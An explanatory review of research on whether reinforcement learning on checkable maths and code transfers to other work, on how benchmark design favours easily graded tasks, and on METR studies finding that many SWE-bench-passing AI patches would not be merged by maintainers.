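The largest gain in the original experiment, on planning, is probably mostly an artefact. Before any training, the same model scored 10.7 on ACPBench when Huan and colleagues tested it and 54.3 when Cheng and colleagues did, so the gap must come from how the two teams ran the test. Measured from 54.3, the original gain would be about 11 points, close to the gain in the repeat.

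### The same answer in a different place

HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. The untrained model scored 35.7 and the imitating copy scored 2.3. Scores that far below chance suggest that the grading program often couldn't find an answer in the model's output, regardless of the model's knowledge.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much this problem inflates reports of transfer. On a test question about a runner's average speed, the original model ends its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After maths training, the model writes just the letter B inside the box that maths graders look for. Both answers are right, but a program that reads only the box marks the first one wrong.

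Lyu compared four pairs of released models with about 7 billion parameters, each pair being a model before and after RLVR on maths. Their answers to general multiple-choice questions were scored in two ways. The average gain was 22.5 points with grading programs from public code, but only 4.0 points with a program that accepted a clearly stated answer anywhere in the same texts. So 82% of the apparent transfer came from a change in where the model wrote its answer. This share was 77% when independent models read the answers, and 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

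The result may not extend to larger models. In a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained by a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from formatting. Lyu also applied some of the grading programs to tests their makers don't use them for, so the 82% isn't a correction to any published score. But the result is a good reason to distrust evidence of transfer in a small model unless the researchers have ruled out formatting as the cause.

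### Law, finance and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested for transfer to professional subjects by comparing 18 released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects the models had practised and fell by 3.19 points in the others. Results varied widely between models. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 elsewhere, while a small maths model gained 5.1 points in maths and 1.7 in everything else.

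Released models differ in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 40,000 problems each. Training on maths helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped with questions about law, finance or medicine. Training on knowledge-heavy questions helped with maths and code, but training on one professional subject did not reliably help with another. A model this small may have learned too little law for better reasoning to help, and a larger one might do better.

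Transfer between similar tasks is easier to find. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), training to find counterexamples that a program could check also raised scores on four standard maths tests. The gain appeared during reinforcement learning, not during the earlier imitation stage.

There is also evidence that training on one profession's tasks improves performance on another's. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model trained on medical tasks, with rewards built by a model instead of an answer key. It gained 5.6 points on legal tasks, 7.4 on finance and 11.0 on consulting. If training helps most on similar tasks, building a check for medical advice may improve legal advice more than further training on algebra would. However, this model differs too much in size and training from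 the ones Hu and colleagues studied for a direct comparison.

### From maths to conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, made the comparison properly for open-ended conversation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, with the same method and number of steps, and changed only the prompts and the source of the reward:

| Practice | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
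|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, checked against a key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, scored by a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Maths practice made the model better at conversation, producing 45% of the gain from chat practice on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. More checkable practice doesn't seem to close the rest of the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many questions, drawn from many subjects and also checked against an answer key, scored about the same as the maths model on both tests.

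Returning to maths training can also undo some of the gains from chat training. When Yin and colleagues gave the chat-trained model another round of maths training, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2.

The conversation scores come from a model judge, and the chat-trained model also learned from a model's preferences, so both may reflect preferences that people don't share. A second judge gave much lower scores but ranked the models in the same order. I am more confident that maths training leaves a gap in conversational skill than I am about the size of that gap.

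Training on chat improved maths performance almost as much as training on maths did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. The runs were short, at about 61,000 attempts each, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Much of the early gain therefore probably comes from bringing out what the starting model could already do, and many kinds of training can do that.

### Staying in character

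A persona is a role that the user or developer assigns in the prompt, such as a kindergartener or a carpenter. It is a simple way to test whether a model keeps its range of expression. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, argue that RLVR acts as a filter on style. The check ignores style, but some styles lead to right answers more often than others. In their simplified mathematical model, when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak:

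share of a style after training ∝ its share before × its chance of a right answer

Suppose a model writes half its solutions in a formal style and half in a childlike voice, and gets 80% of the formal ones and 40% of the childlike ones right. After training, two thirds of its solutions are formal, even though no one intended to train it to write formally.

Oh and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using an automatic check of its answers. Its score for staying in character on PersonaGym, a role-playing benchmark, fell from 3.19 to 3.06. Training it to imitate GSM8K's written solutions instead lowered the score to 2.53. Their remedy, PerMix-RLVR, puts a random persona in front of each maths problem during training and keeps the same check. This raised the score to 3.41 with no loss of accuracy in maths.

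The drop from ordinary RLVR is small and was measured in only one small model. But the remedy is easy to apply, and its success suggests that some losses come from a narrow set of prompts rather than from automatic checking itself.

### Transfer tests that have answer keys

Almost all the main results on transfer come from tests scored by programs or model judges. All twelve tests that Huan and colleagues used are scored automatically, and the medical tests in *Breaking Barriers* include exam questions with known answers. Such tests can show whether skill carries over from checkable maths to checkable medicine, but not whether a model has become better at deciding what to ask a frightened patient or at advising a client to settle.

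Open-ended research is even less covered. Nobody in these studies gave a model a vague question before and after maths training and asked experts which version had investigated it better. A useful experiment would do this for legal memos, essays and research plans. The experts shouldn't know which version wrote which text, and the two versions should use the same layout. (Studies in which people grade AI work exist, but they mostly compare finished systems, so they can't isolate the effect of one kind of training.)

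### New ability or more reliable ability

There is a separate dispute about whether RLVR adds ability even on the tasks a model practises. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose a test has only two problems:

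| | Solves problem A | Solves problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% of attempts | 3% of attempts | 16.5% | 97.6% |
| After training | 90% of attempts | Never | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better when each model gets one attempt, but with a hundred attempts the untrained model solves nearly every problem, while the trained model can no longer solve problem B.

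Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in maths, code and questions about images. Trained models did better at small *k*, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths and science benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 points at *k* = 128. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and sometimes narrows the range of problems it can solve. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new abilities.

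A model given hundreds of attempts can guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on GSM8K. For 24 of the 25 such problems that the untrained model had solved, at least one solution used sound reasoning. Code is also unlikely to pass by luck when there are many tests.

Other researchers reply that training runs have been too short. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and Cheng and colleagues both cite earlier work in which longer training widened the range of problems a model could solve. Longer training could plausibly help because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in a group of 16. If training returns to the problem 100 times, that chance rises to about 80%, and each success makes the next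 one more likely.

Cheng and colleagues' own run had only 200 steps, but it already gave mixed results. These are the scores of the Qwen model before and after maths training:

| Test | pass@1 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 |
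| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |

Each AIME has 30 problems, so those two changes at 1,024 attempts amount to two problems each, in opposite directions. On GPQA-Diamond, random guessing among four options would almost certainly produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries, so the untrained model's perfect score means little. The trained model's small drop is more informative, because it means the model never chose the right option on a few questions. BoxNet is the clearest case of a wider range, and also the test where the untrained model succeeded least often.

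Cheng and colleagues also had a language model sort solutions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies weren't necessarily new, since 16 answers are too few to reveal one the untrained model rarely used.

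Cai and colleagues got past the limit by adding outside help. Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. In each round, they then picked 20 problems that the model could barely solve or couldn't solve at all, showed it a stronger model's solutions, and resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models. This result counts against the claim that training can't widen a model's range, but it is consistent with Yue and colleagues' account of where new ability comes from, and the method needs a teacher that can already solve the problems.

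All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. OpenAI's proofs of open problems can't settle the dispute either, because outsiders can't find out what the unreleased model could do before its reinforcement learning.

The dispute matters less than it seems for work that can't be checked. A success among 1,024 attempts is useful only if something, such as a proof checker, can pick it out. Someone who asks for advice about a job offer gets one answer, so better reliability would be valuable even if training added no new ability. The loss of variety could matter more in creative work, where a writer may want twenty different openings for a story. Cheng and colleagues counted strategies only on questions with right answers, so the size of that loss in writing is still unknown.

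## Whether benchmarks are chosen because they are easy to grade

Almost every test of transfer uses an answer key or a model judge, so it can't show how models do on work that neither can grade. Some researchers similarly complain that builders of benchmarks in general pick tasks because they are easy to grade, which makes scores rise faster than AI improves at work as a whole. Defenders of benchmarks reply that a score nobody can reproduce is of little use, and that plenty of important work is easy to grade.

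### The streetlight argument

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks people have mostly looked for signs of job automation where it is easy to look rather than where they are likely to find them. He argues in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) that researchers need to run a benchmark automatically, quickly and regularly, which limits them to "clean", closed-ended tasks, although real jobs are full of messier ones.

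Ho's example is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from a wide range of occupations. Hundreds of experts helped build it, which probably cost millions of dollars. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, yet in February 2026 Ho still saw only muted effects on the economy.

GDPval doesn't quite fit his explanation, because in its original form human experts grade it. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, points to a different limitation on an Epoch podcast, which is that the tasks are self-contained. The model gets the documents it needs and a clear assignment, and usually produces another document. An employee often has to find out which documents matter and what the client really wants. A task can therefore be hard to grade and still be much more clearly defined than a job. Companies also take time to change how they work, which could delay the economic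 effects even if the benchmark were perfect.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that if a task is described precisely enough for a benchmark to score it automatically, developers can also train models on it. Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for reinforcement learning. Hiding the test questions gives only partial protection, because developers can train on tasks that closely resemble them.

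The argument is a little too strong, since a model that always fails learns nothing from even a perfect check. But it explains how a benchmark can become less representative after its release. Once models start to succeed at its tasks, developers can train them on thousands of similar ones, which they can't do for work that has no automatic check.

### How a task gets into a benchmark

A benchmark can end up skewed even if its builders don't prefer easy grading. This can happen if they start with a fair sample of office work and then drop the tasks that cause trouble.

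Some tasks take too long for people to grade. If an expert needs ten minutes per answer, grading one model on 1,000 tasks takes 167 hours. Grading 50 versions of the model during training would take over 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's working time. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch, says on the Epoch AI podcast that human grading on this scale would have been "ludicrous".

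The team also has to drop tasks where the same answer can get different scores. If the same report earns 6 out of 10 on Monday and 8 on Friday, nobody can tell whether a new model that earns 8 is better. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) is a guide to designing tasks, based on experience with Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work through a text command line. It calls for checks that can run hundreds of times without a failure.

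Bercovich tells builders to reject tasks with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". As a rough guide, he imagines two experts who each write a check after reading only the task description. If the description is good enough, any solution that passes one check will pass the other.

AI laboratories choose which benchmarks to report, and one that needs a panel of experts to grade every new model is at a disadvantage. This is one reason to believe Wei's remark that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular.

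Bercovich also insists that tasks be realistic, meaning that somebody is paid to do them and a professional would recognise them as part of the job. Most of the first Terminal-Bench tasks came from problems that contributors had faced at work. But real tasks can still be a skewed sample of work. An engineer might repair a database one day and talk a colleague out of a bad design the next, and only the database repair could get into the benchmark.

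A task that is easy to grade can still take a lot of work to build. Some Terminal-Bench tasks took months of discussion and well over forty hours of work by an author and a reviewer. Automatic grading saves work later, each time someone runs the check.

### When training and testing share a filter

A benchmark made up only of checkable tasks can overstate a model's progress on all work. Suppose 30% of all work is checkable, and a model succeeds at 60% of that work and 30% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30 = 39%. After a year of training that concentrates on checkable tasks, the two rates rise to 90% and 40%, and the overall rate rises to 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40 = 55%. The benchmark would show a gain of 30 points, but the overall gain would be 16.

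Choosing checkable tasks for the benchmark isn't enough to cause this difference. If training had added 16 points to both kinds of work, the benchmark would have risen from 60% to 76% and all work from 39% to 55%. The benchmark would have been 21 points too high in both years, but it would have shown the right gain. The gain is wrong only when training favours the same tasks as the benchmark:

| | Benchmark samples all work | Benchmark samples only checkable work |
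|---|---|---|
| Training helps all work equally | +16 | +16 |
| Training helps checkable work more | +16 | +30 |

Benchmarks can also understate progress. Suppose developers then find good ways to train on the other 70% of work, and success there rises from 40% to 60% while success on checkable tasks rises from 90% to 95%. The benchmark score rises by 5 points, but the success rate across all work rises by 15.5. Progress would look slow because the benchmark score was already close to its maximum.

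Nobody knows the real figures. The share of work that counts as checkable would be hard to measure because it depends on how much people are willing to spend on building checks.

### What benchmarks contain

The best evidence on how benchmarks score answers comes from Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. Many benchmarks combine several methods of scoring:

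| Scoring method | Benchmarks that use it | Benchmarks that use nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a known answer | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Match with partial credit | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Model judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Only about eight of the 445 benchmarks relied on human ratings alone. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their tasks from readily available data. Ready-made data can distort results. For example, the AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on those problems doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

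The table fits the streetlight argument but doesn't prove it. Exact match may simply be the best way to score many of these abilities, and a review of finished benchmarks can't show which tasks their builders rejected. The review also doesn't cover GDPval or other recent benchmarks of professional work.

Comparing benchmarks with the work people actually do gives a better idea of what is missing. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to occupations and skills in O\*NET, a US government database of jobs. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with only 7.6% of US employment. Other fields had few tasks even though people in them do most of their work on a computer:

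| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks also favoured two skills, getting information and working with computers, and included very little interaction with other people.

Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to convenience, particularly a preference for tasks with clear instructions and easily verified results. But their figures show only which fields are neglected. They didn't measure how checkable the work in each field is, so they can't separate checkability from other possible causes. One is familiarity, since benchmark builders are mostly programmers (at least in academic computer science) and know their own job best. Another is access to material, since programmers publish much of their work, while law firms keep client documents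 confidential.

Engineering does not fit well with the idea that benchmarks are chosen because they are easy to grade. A program can check many engineering results, such as whether the stresses in a proposed bridge stay within safe limits, yet engineering has half as many examples as management. A fairer test would compare tasks within a single occupation. For example, experts could rate how easily each task in a lawyer's week can be checked, and researchers could then see whether benchmarks mostly include the tasks that are easiest to check.

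An audit with a wider range of benchmarks found a similar gap in management. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 public benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 general work activities and found none for 17 of the activities, all of them physical or managerial. The physical gaps are expected, since most language models can't do physical work. "Developing Objectives and Strategies" had only two benchmarks, and one of those was a bar exam.

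Such counts depend heavily on how researchers match tasks to skills. Wang and colleagues looked at far fewer benchmarks, yet found at least one task for 85.4% of the skills on their list. If one task that involves a little planning counts as covering planning, the gaps mostly disappear.

### What happens to benchmarks that people grade

People do sometimes build benchmarks that are hard to grade. *JobBench* (2026), a benchmark of work that experts would like to delegate, lists several examples. GDPval uses expert graders, PRBench uses rubrics written by experts in law and finance, and the Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects.

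Ease of grading may still affect how people use a benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues note that GDPval results commonly come from GDPval-AA, a version in which a language model grades the work instead of experts. This is perhaps the clearest sign of pressure towards automatic grading, because the tasks already existed and people changed how they graded them. The tasks are still open-ended, but a cheaper judge has replaced the experts, so it matters how closely its grades agree with theirs.

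Even researchers who study the flaws of benchmarks face the same pressure to choose ones that are easy to grade. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to find out whether the tests measure what their builders claim. They left out every benchmark that required human evaluation so that they could score all the answers automatically.

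### What repeatable scores are good for

The researchers had a good reason to use automatic grading. Grading tens of thousands of answers by hand would have made the study impossible, and without the study nobody would have found the problems it reports.

Repeatable scoring lets separate groups compare their models, because the same answer gets the same mark from each group. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, citing the statistician David Donoho's description of shared benchmarks as the "secret sauce" behind fifty years of progress in machine learning. They also admit that their preferred alternative, a few long tasks that people examine closely, can't reliably rank models, since two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents.

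The number of tasks also matters. If a model succeeds half the time, its score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 independent tasks and about 16 points on ten. A developer could detect an improvement from 50% to 60% with the large automatic test, but would probably miss it with ten tasks, even if the people grading them never made a mistake.

People do disagree, including about benchmarks. When two reviewers independently described the same papers for Bean and colleagues, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers were experts answering set questions about published papers, which should be easier than deciding which of two business strategies is wiser.

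Model judges are cheaper than people but don't solve the problem of vague criteria. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* found that scores on tests of complex instructions depended on how the instructions were worded, and that model judges made the scores less stable. A messy task may be closer to real work, but a change in its score is harder to interpret.

Crude human grading can still be useful when models fail badly. For the Remote Labor Index, graders decide whether a customer would probably have accepted the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. Epoch AI's Burnham recalls a model that was asked to draw the Superman logo and submitted an unrecognisable blob, which graders could reject without an expert panel. He expects that as the work improves, graders will need to make finer and more difficult judgements.

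Burnham also thinks critics blame benchmarks for readers' mistakes. A high score on GPQA's graduate-level science questions shows that a model can answer questions like those, not that it can do a scientist's job. Adamczewski is less comfortable with this defence. If told in 2020 that AI would get half of such questions right, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than those that followed. He accepts that he was naive, but suspects that the complexity of long real-world tasks may be inherently difficult to capture in a benchmark.

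### Tasks that are easy to grade and matter in themselves

If a benchmark consists of problems people want solved, its results are useful even if we can't generalise from them. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems collects mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but for which a program can check a proposed solution. If a model solves one of them, some mathematician has an answer they wanted.

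This is a strong counterexample to the idea that easy grading means trivial work, but its problems are still selected partly for how they can be graded. The mathematician who contributes a problem also writes the program that checks solutions to it, and Epoch AI's Burnham says the bottleneck is finding suitable problems. He calls the requirements "somewhat unnatural": a problem must be unsolved and interesting, and its solution must happen to be checkable by a program. Questions that ask for an object with certain properties may qualify, but the requirements rule out asking for a deeper explanation of why a known theorem is true, which mathematicians value highly.

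Optimisation benchmarks have a similar appeal, because nobody has to know the best possible result in advance. AlgoTune measures how much faster an AI system can make numerical programs, and PostTrainBench measures how well it carries out the later stages of training another model. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points out that such tests remain useful after AI passes the best human result, since a faster program is still worth having.

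MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with the evaluation organisation METR, tests AI models on large software projects. The model has to reproduce an existing program without seeing its source code, but it can read the documentation and run the original any number of times to compare outputs. The builders can vary the difficulty by choosing programs of anywhere from ten lines to tens of millions. AI can already reproduce one program whose original has about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guesses would take an unaided engineer several weeks.

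These examples show that a lot of work is easy to grade and that some of it is valuable, but not what share of all valuable work is easy to grade. MirrorCode, for instance, fully defines what the software should do, and deciding that is the hardest part of many projects.

### Scores that are too low

The streetlight argument suggests that benchmarks overstate what AI can do, but its supporters think benchmarks can also understate it. An agent may be able to book a flight but fail the test because the website requires it to prove that it is human. Kapoor and colleagues list other incidental obstacles, such as limits on how often an agent may use a service and buttons that don't respond properly. Suppose an agent could complete 80% of a benchmark's tasks, but such obstacles block a quarter of those, so it scores 60%. Removing the obstacles would raise its score by 20 points without any change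 in its ability.

Small budgets can also hold scores down. Anthropic's attempt to have its Claude model build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, cost about $20,000. Repeating an experiment like that for hundreds of tasks would cost millions of dollars, so most benchmarks give the model less time and money than a serious user might. They measure average performance on a small budget, but someone worried about what AI will soon make possible needs to know its best performance on a large one.

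Automatic grading also marks some correct answers wrong. Desai and colleagues compared some of their results with HELM, an earlier large study of language models. The average rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on the four that required an exact match with a free-form answer, probably because HELM had shown the models examples of the expected format. Only three models appeared in both studies, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a format mismatch can change which model ranks highest.

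A benchmark can therefore overstate how well AI does in a field as a whole while understating how well it does on the particular tasks in the benchmark. These errors have different causes, so they won't reliably cancel out.

### Whether agreement between benchmarks answers the critics

If the models that are best at mathematics are also best at coding, science and everything else anyone tests, they may also be best at untested work. The skew in benchmarks would then matter much less.

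Different benchmarks often rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared the rankings from 17 benchmarks using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This agreement is the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability.

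Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations, because such models differ on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age, but it would barely predict vocabulary among ten-year-olds. The most useful comparison would be between models released within a few months of each other.

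A more basic problem is that even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't be evidence that progress is equally fast on checkable work and other work. In the invented example above, the newer model is better at both checkable work (90% against 60%) and other work (40% against 30%). The models rank in the same order on both, so the rank correlation is 1, yet the newer model gained three times as much on checkable work.

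The agreement also comes only from benchmarks that researchers could use to score many models, which in practice means automatically scored ones. Desai and colleagues found that tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge ranked models so similarly that the two labels hardly seemed to describe different abilities. Summarisation, the most open-ended of the four capabilities they studied, was the exception. This may be a sign that agreement weakens as answers become harder to check, but poor automatic scoring of summaries would also weaken it.

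They also tested whether the scoring format affects how models rank, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests. The formats were multiple choice, free answers scored by exact match, and free answers scored by a model judge. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they grouped the formats into just two, model-judged and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a subject no longer predicted higher agreement.

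This is the best evidence here against extending the correlation to work that can't be checked automatically. If switching from an answer key to a model judge changes which models look good, switching to a human expert could change it again. But the change may come partly from what the benchmarks test, because the model-judged group included tests of refusing harmful requests, and a model that is good at reasoning isn't necessarily good at refusing. The statistical test allows for differences in subject, but with so few benchmarks it may not fully separate these from differences in grading.

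Other results suggest that a single scale doesn't fully describe models' performance, even on automatic benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large common factor and a much smaller second one, which was only borderline significant. It describes the second factor as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps at maths.

Researchers could test the correlation argument by choosing a dozen models released in the same few months and giving them tasks that have no answer key. Experts would then grade the work without knowing which model produced it. If their ranking matched the Epoch index, the index would be useful well beyond the tasks it includes. To find out whether progress on these tasks is as fast as progress on the index, researchers would also need to repeat the test with later models and compare the gains.

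### Epoch's proposals for new benchmarks

Epoch's own suggestions partly accept the critics' case. Epoch AI describes the usual recipe for a reasoning benchmark as text-only tasks that are easy to grade, that experts can do in several hours, and that experts still do better than AI. Models have now saturated many benchmarks of this kind, so it advises builders to give up at least one of these features:

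| Feature the builder gives up | Example |
|---|---|
| Text only | Finding the step in a furniture manual that first uses each labelled part (top models scored about 40%) |
| Short tasks | Getting better at a card game over a long series of matches |
| Easy grading | Publishing an article in a law review |
| Experts do better than AI | Solving open mathematics problems |

The first two recommendations and the last are all compatible with easy grading, so a benchmark could follow most of this advice and still leave out work that can't be checked.

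For the remaining case, Epoch suggests using systems in which people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. The organisers had refined those criteria over decades, so nobody had to invent a grading system for AI. Short-story contests and best-paper awards at research conferences could work similarly.

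Such competitions give fewer and slower results than a grading program does. A contest may take months to produce a single verdict, and the judges may change from year to year. Competitions also exist mainly for finished pieces of writing. A manager's decision to reorganise a department isn't normally judged by a panel, so this approach would still miss much of the managerial work that both audits found neglected.

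## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program, and its maintainers, the developers in charge of it, decide whether to merge the change into the main code. Automated tests can grade the same change in minutes, so software allows an unusually direct comparison between an automatic grade and a human one.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

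SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as a report on GitHub, usually of a bug, that a developer later resolved with a patch (a set of changes to the code). Most of the problems are small. The engineers who vetted the benchmark estimated that about 90% of the fixes would take an experienced developer less than an hour (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

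The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own patch. It doesn't see the tests, which are of two kinds:

- **Tests of the fix** fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved.
- **Regression tests** pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the patch hasn't broken something else.

A patch counts as correct only if every test passes. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. One test checks that the program can open that date without crashing, and the regression tests open ordinary dates. A patch that makes the program display 1 March instead would pass every test, but users would see the wrong date.

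A maintainer would probably notice the wrong date. Maintainers also care about things the benchmark's tests don't check: whether other developers can read the code, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it comes with documentation and new tests.

### Fifteen patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In an early 2025 experiment by METR, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete their tasks when they used AI tools. METR (2026) has since tried to test whether newer tools help, but considers the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI.

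The original slowdown was puzzling because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from the same period, could complete about half of a set of automatically graded tasks that take people an hour. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, examined one possible explanation, that automatic grading overrates the work.

METR took 18 tasks from two of the projects in the experiment. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. Claude worked alone, and its patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes.

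None of the 15 patches was good enough to merge, but 11 had already failed the tests, so the tests and the reviewers disagreed about only four. If half of all passing patches were good enough to merge, a sample of four would still contain no good ones about one time in 16.

The reviewers recorded five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
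| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only the first row shows a large difference. Patches that passed the tests had the other problems about as often as patches that failed, though with only four patches, each one shifts the rate by 25 percentage points.

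METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing patch, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task. Patches that weren't acceptable as finished work might still have been useful as drafts. These estimates are rough and came from METR's researchers, who don't maintain the projects. Both projects are large and have strict standards, while a developer writing a script for private use might not care about missing documentation.

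### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR published a much larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, in March 2026. METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the benchmark's problems and either accepted each patch or asked for changes. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

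METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged in the past, without telling the maintainers who had written which patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. A rejection therefore doesn't always mean that a patch is bad, since maintainers disagree with each other and standards change. METR allowed for this by comparing the models with the human patches:

adjusted acceptance = share of problems where maintainers accept the model's patch ÷ 0.68

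If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. A model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

On average, acceptance was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Those two gaps are enough to work out the approximate averages:

| Measure | Average for the five models |
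|---|---|
| Patch passes the tests | 58% |
| Maintainer accepts the patch | 23% |
| Acceptance after adjustment | 33% |

Maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

The adjustment depends on only 47 human patches, and METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty this causes. With a sample that small, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. There is clearly a gap, but its exact size is uncertain.

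The gap between the models' test scores and maintainers' judgments remained when METR tried a more lenient standard, so fussiness about details doesn't explain it either. Under this standard, a patch counted as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met the standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

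The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between those two projects may only reflect who reviewed the code.

### Why maintainers turned patches down

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality, such as wordy code or a failure to follow the project's style. A more serious reason was that the patch broke other parts of the program, and the most serious was that it didn't solve the reported problem. Maintainers gave all three reasons for rejecting patches that had passed every test, so the tests missed faults in what the code did as well as in how it was written.

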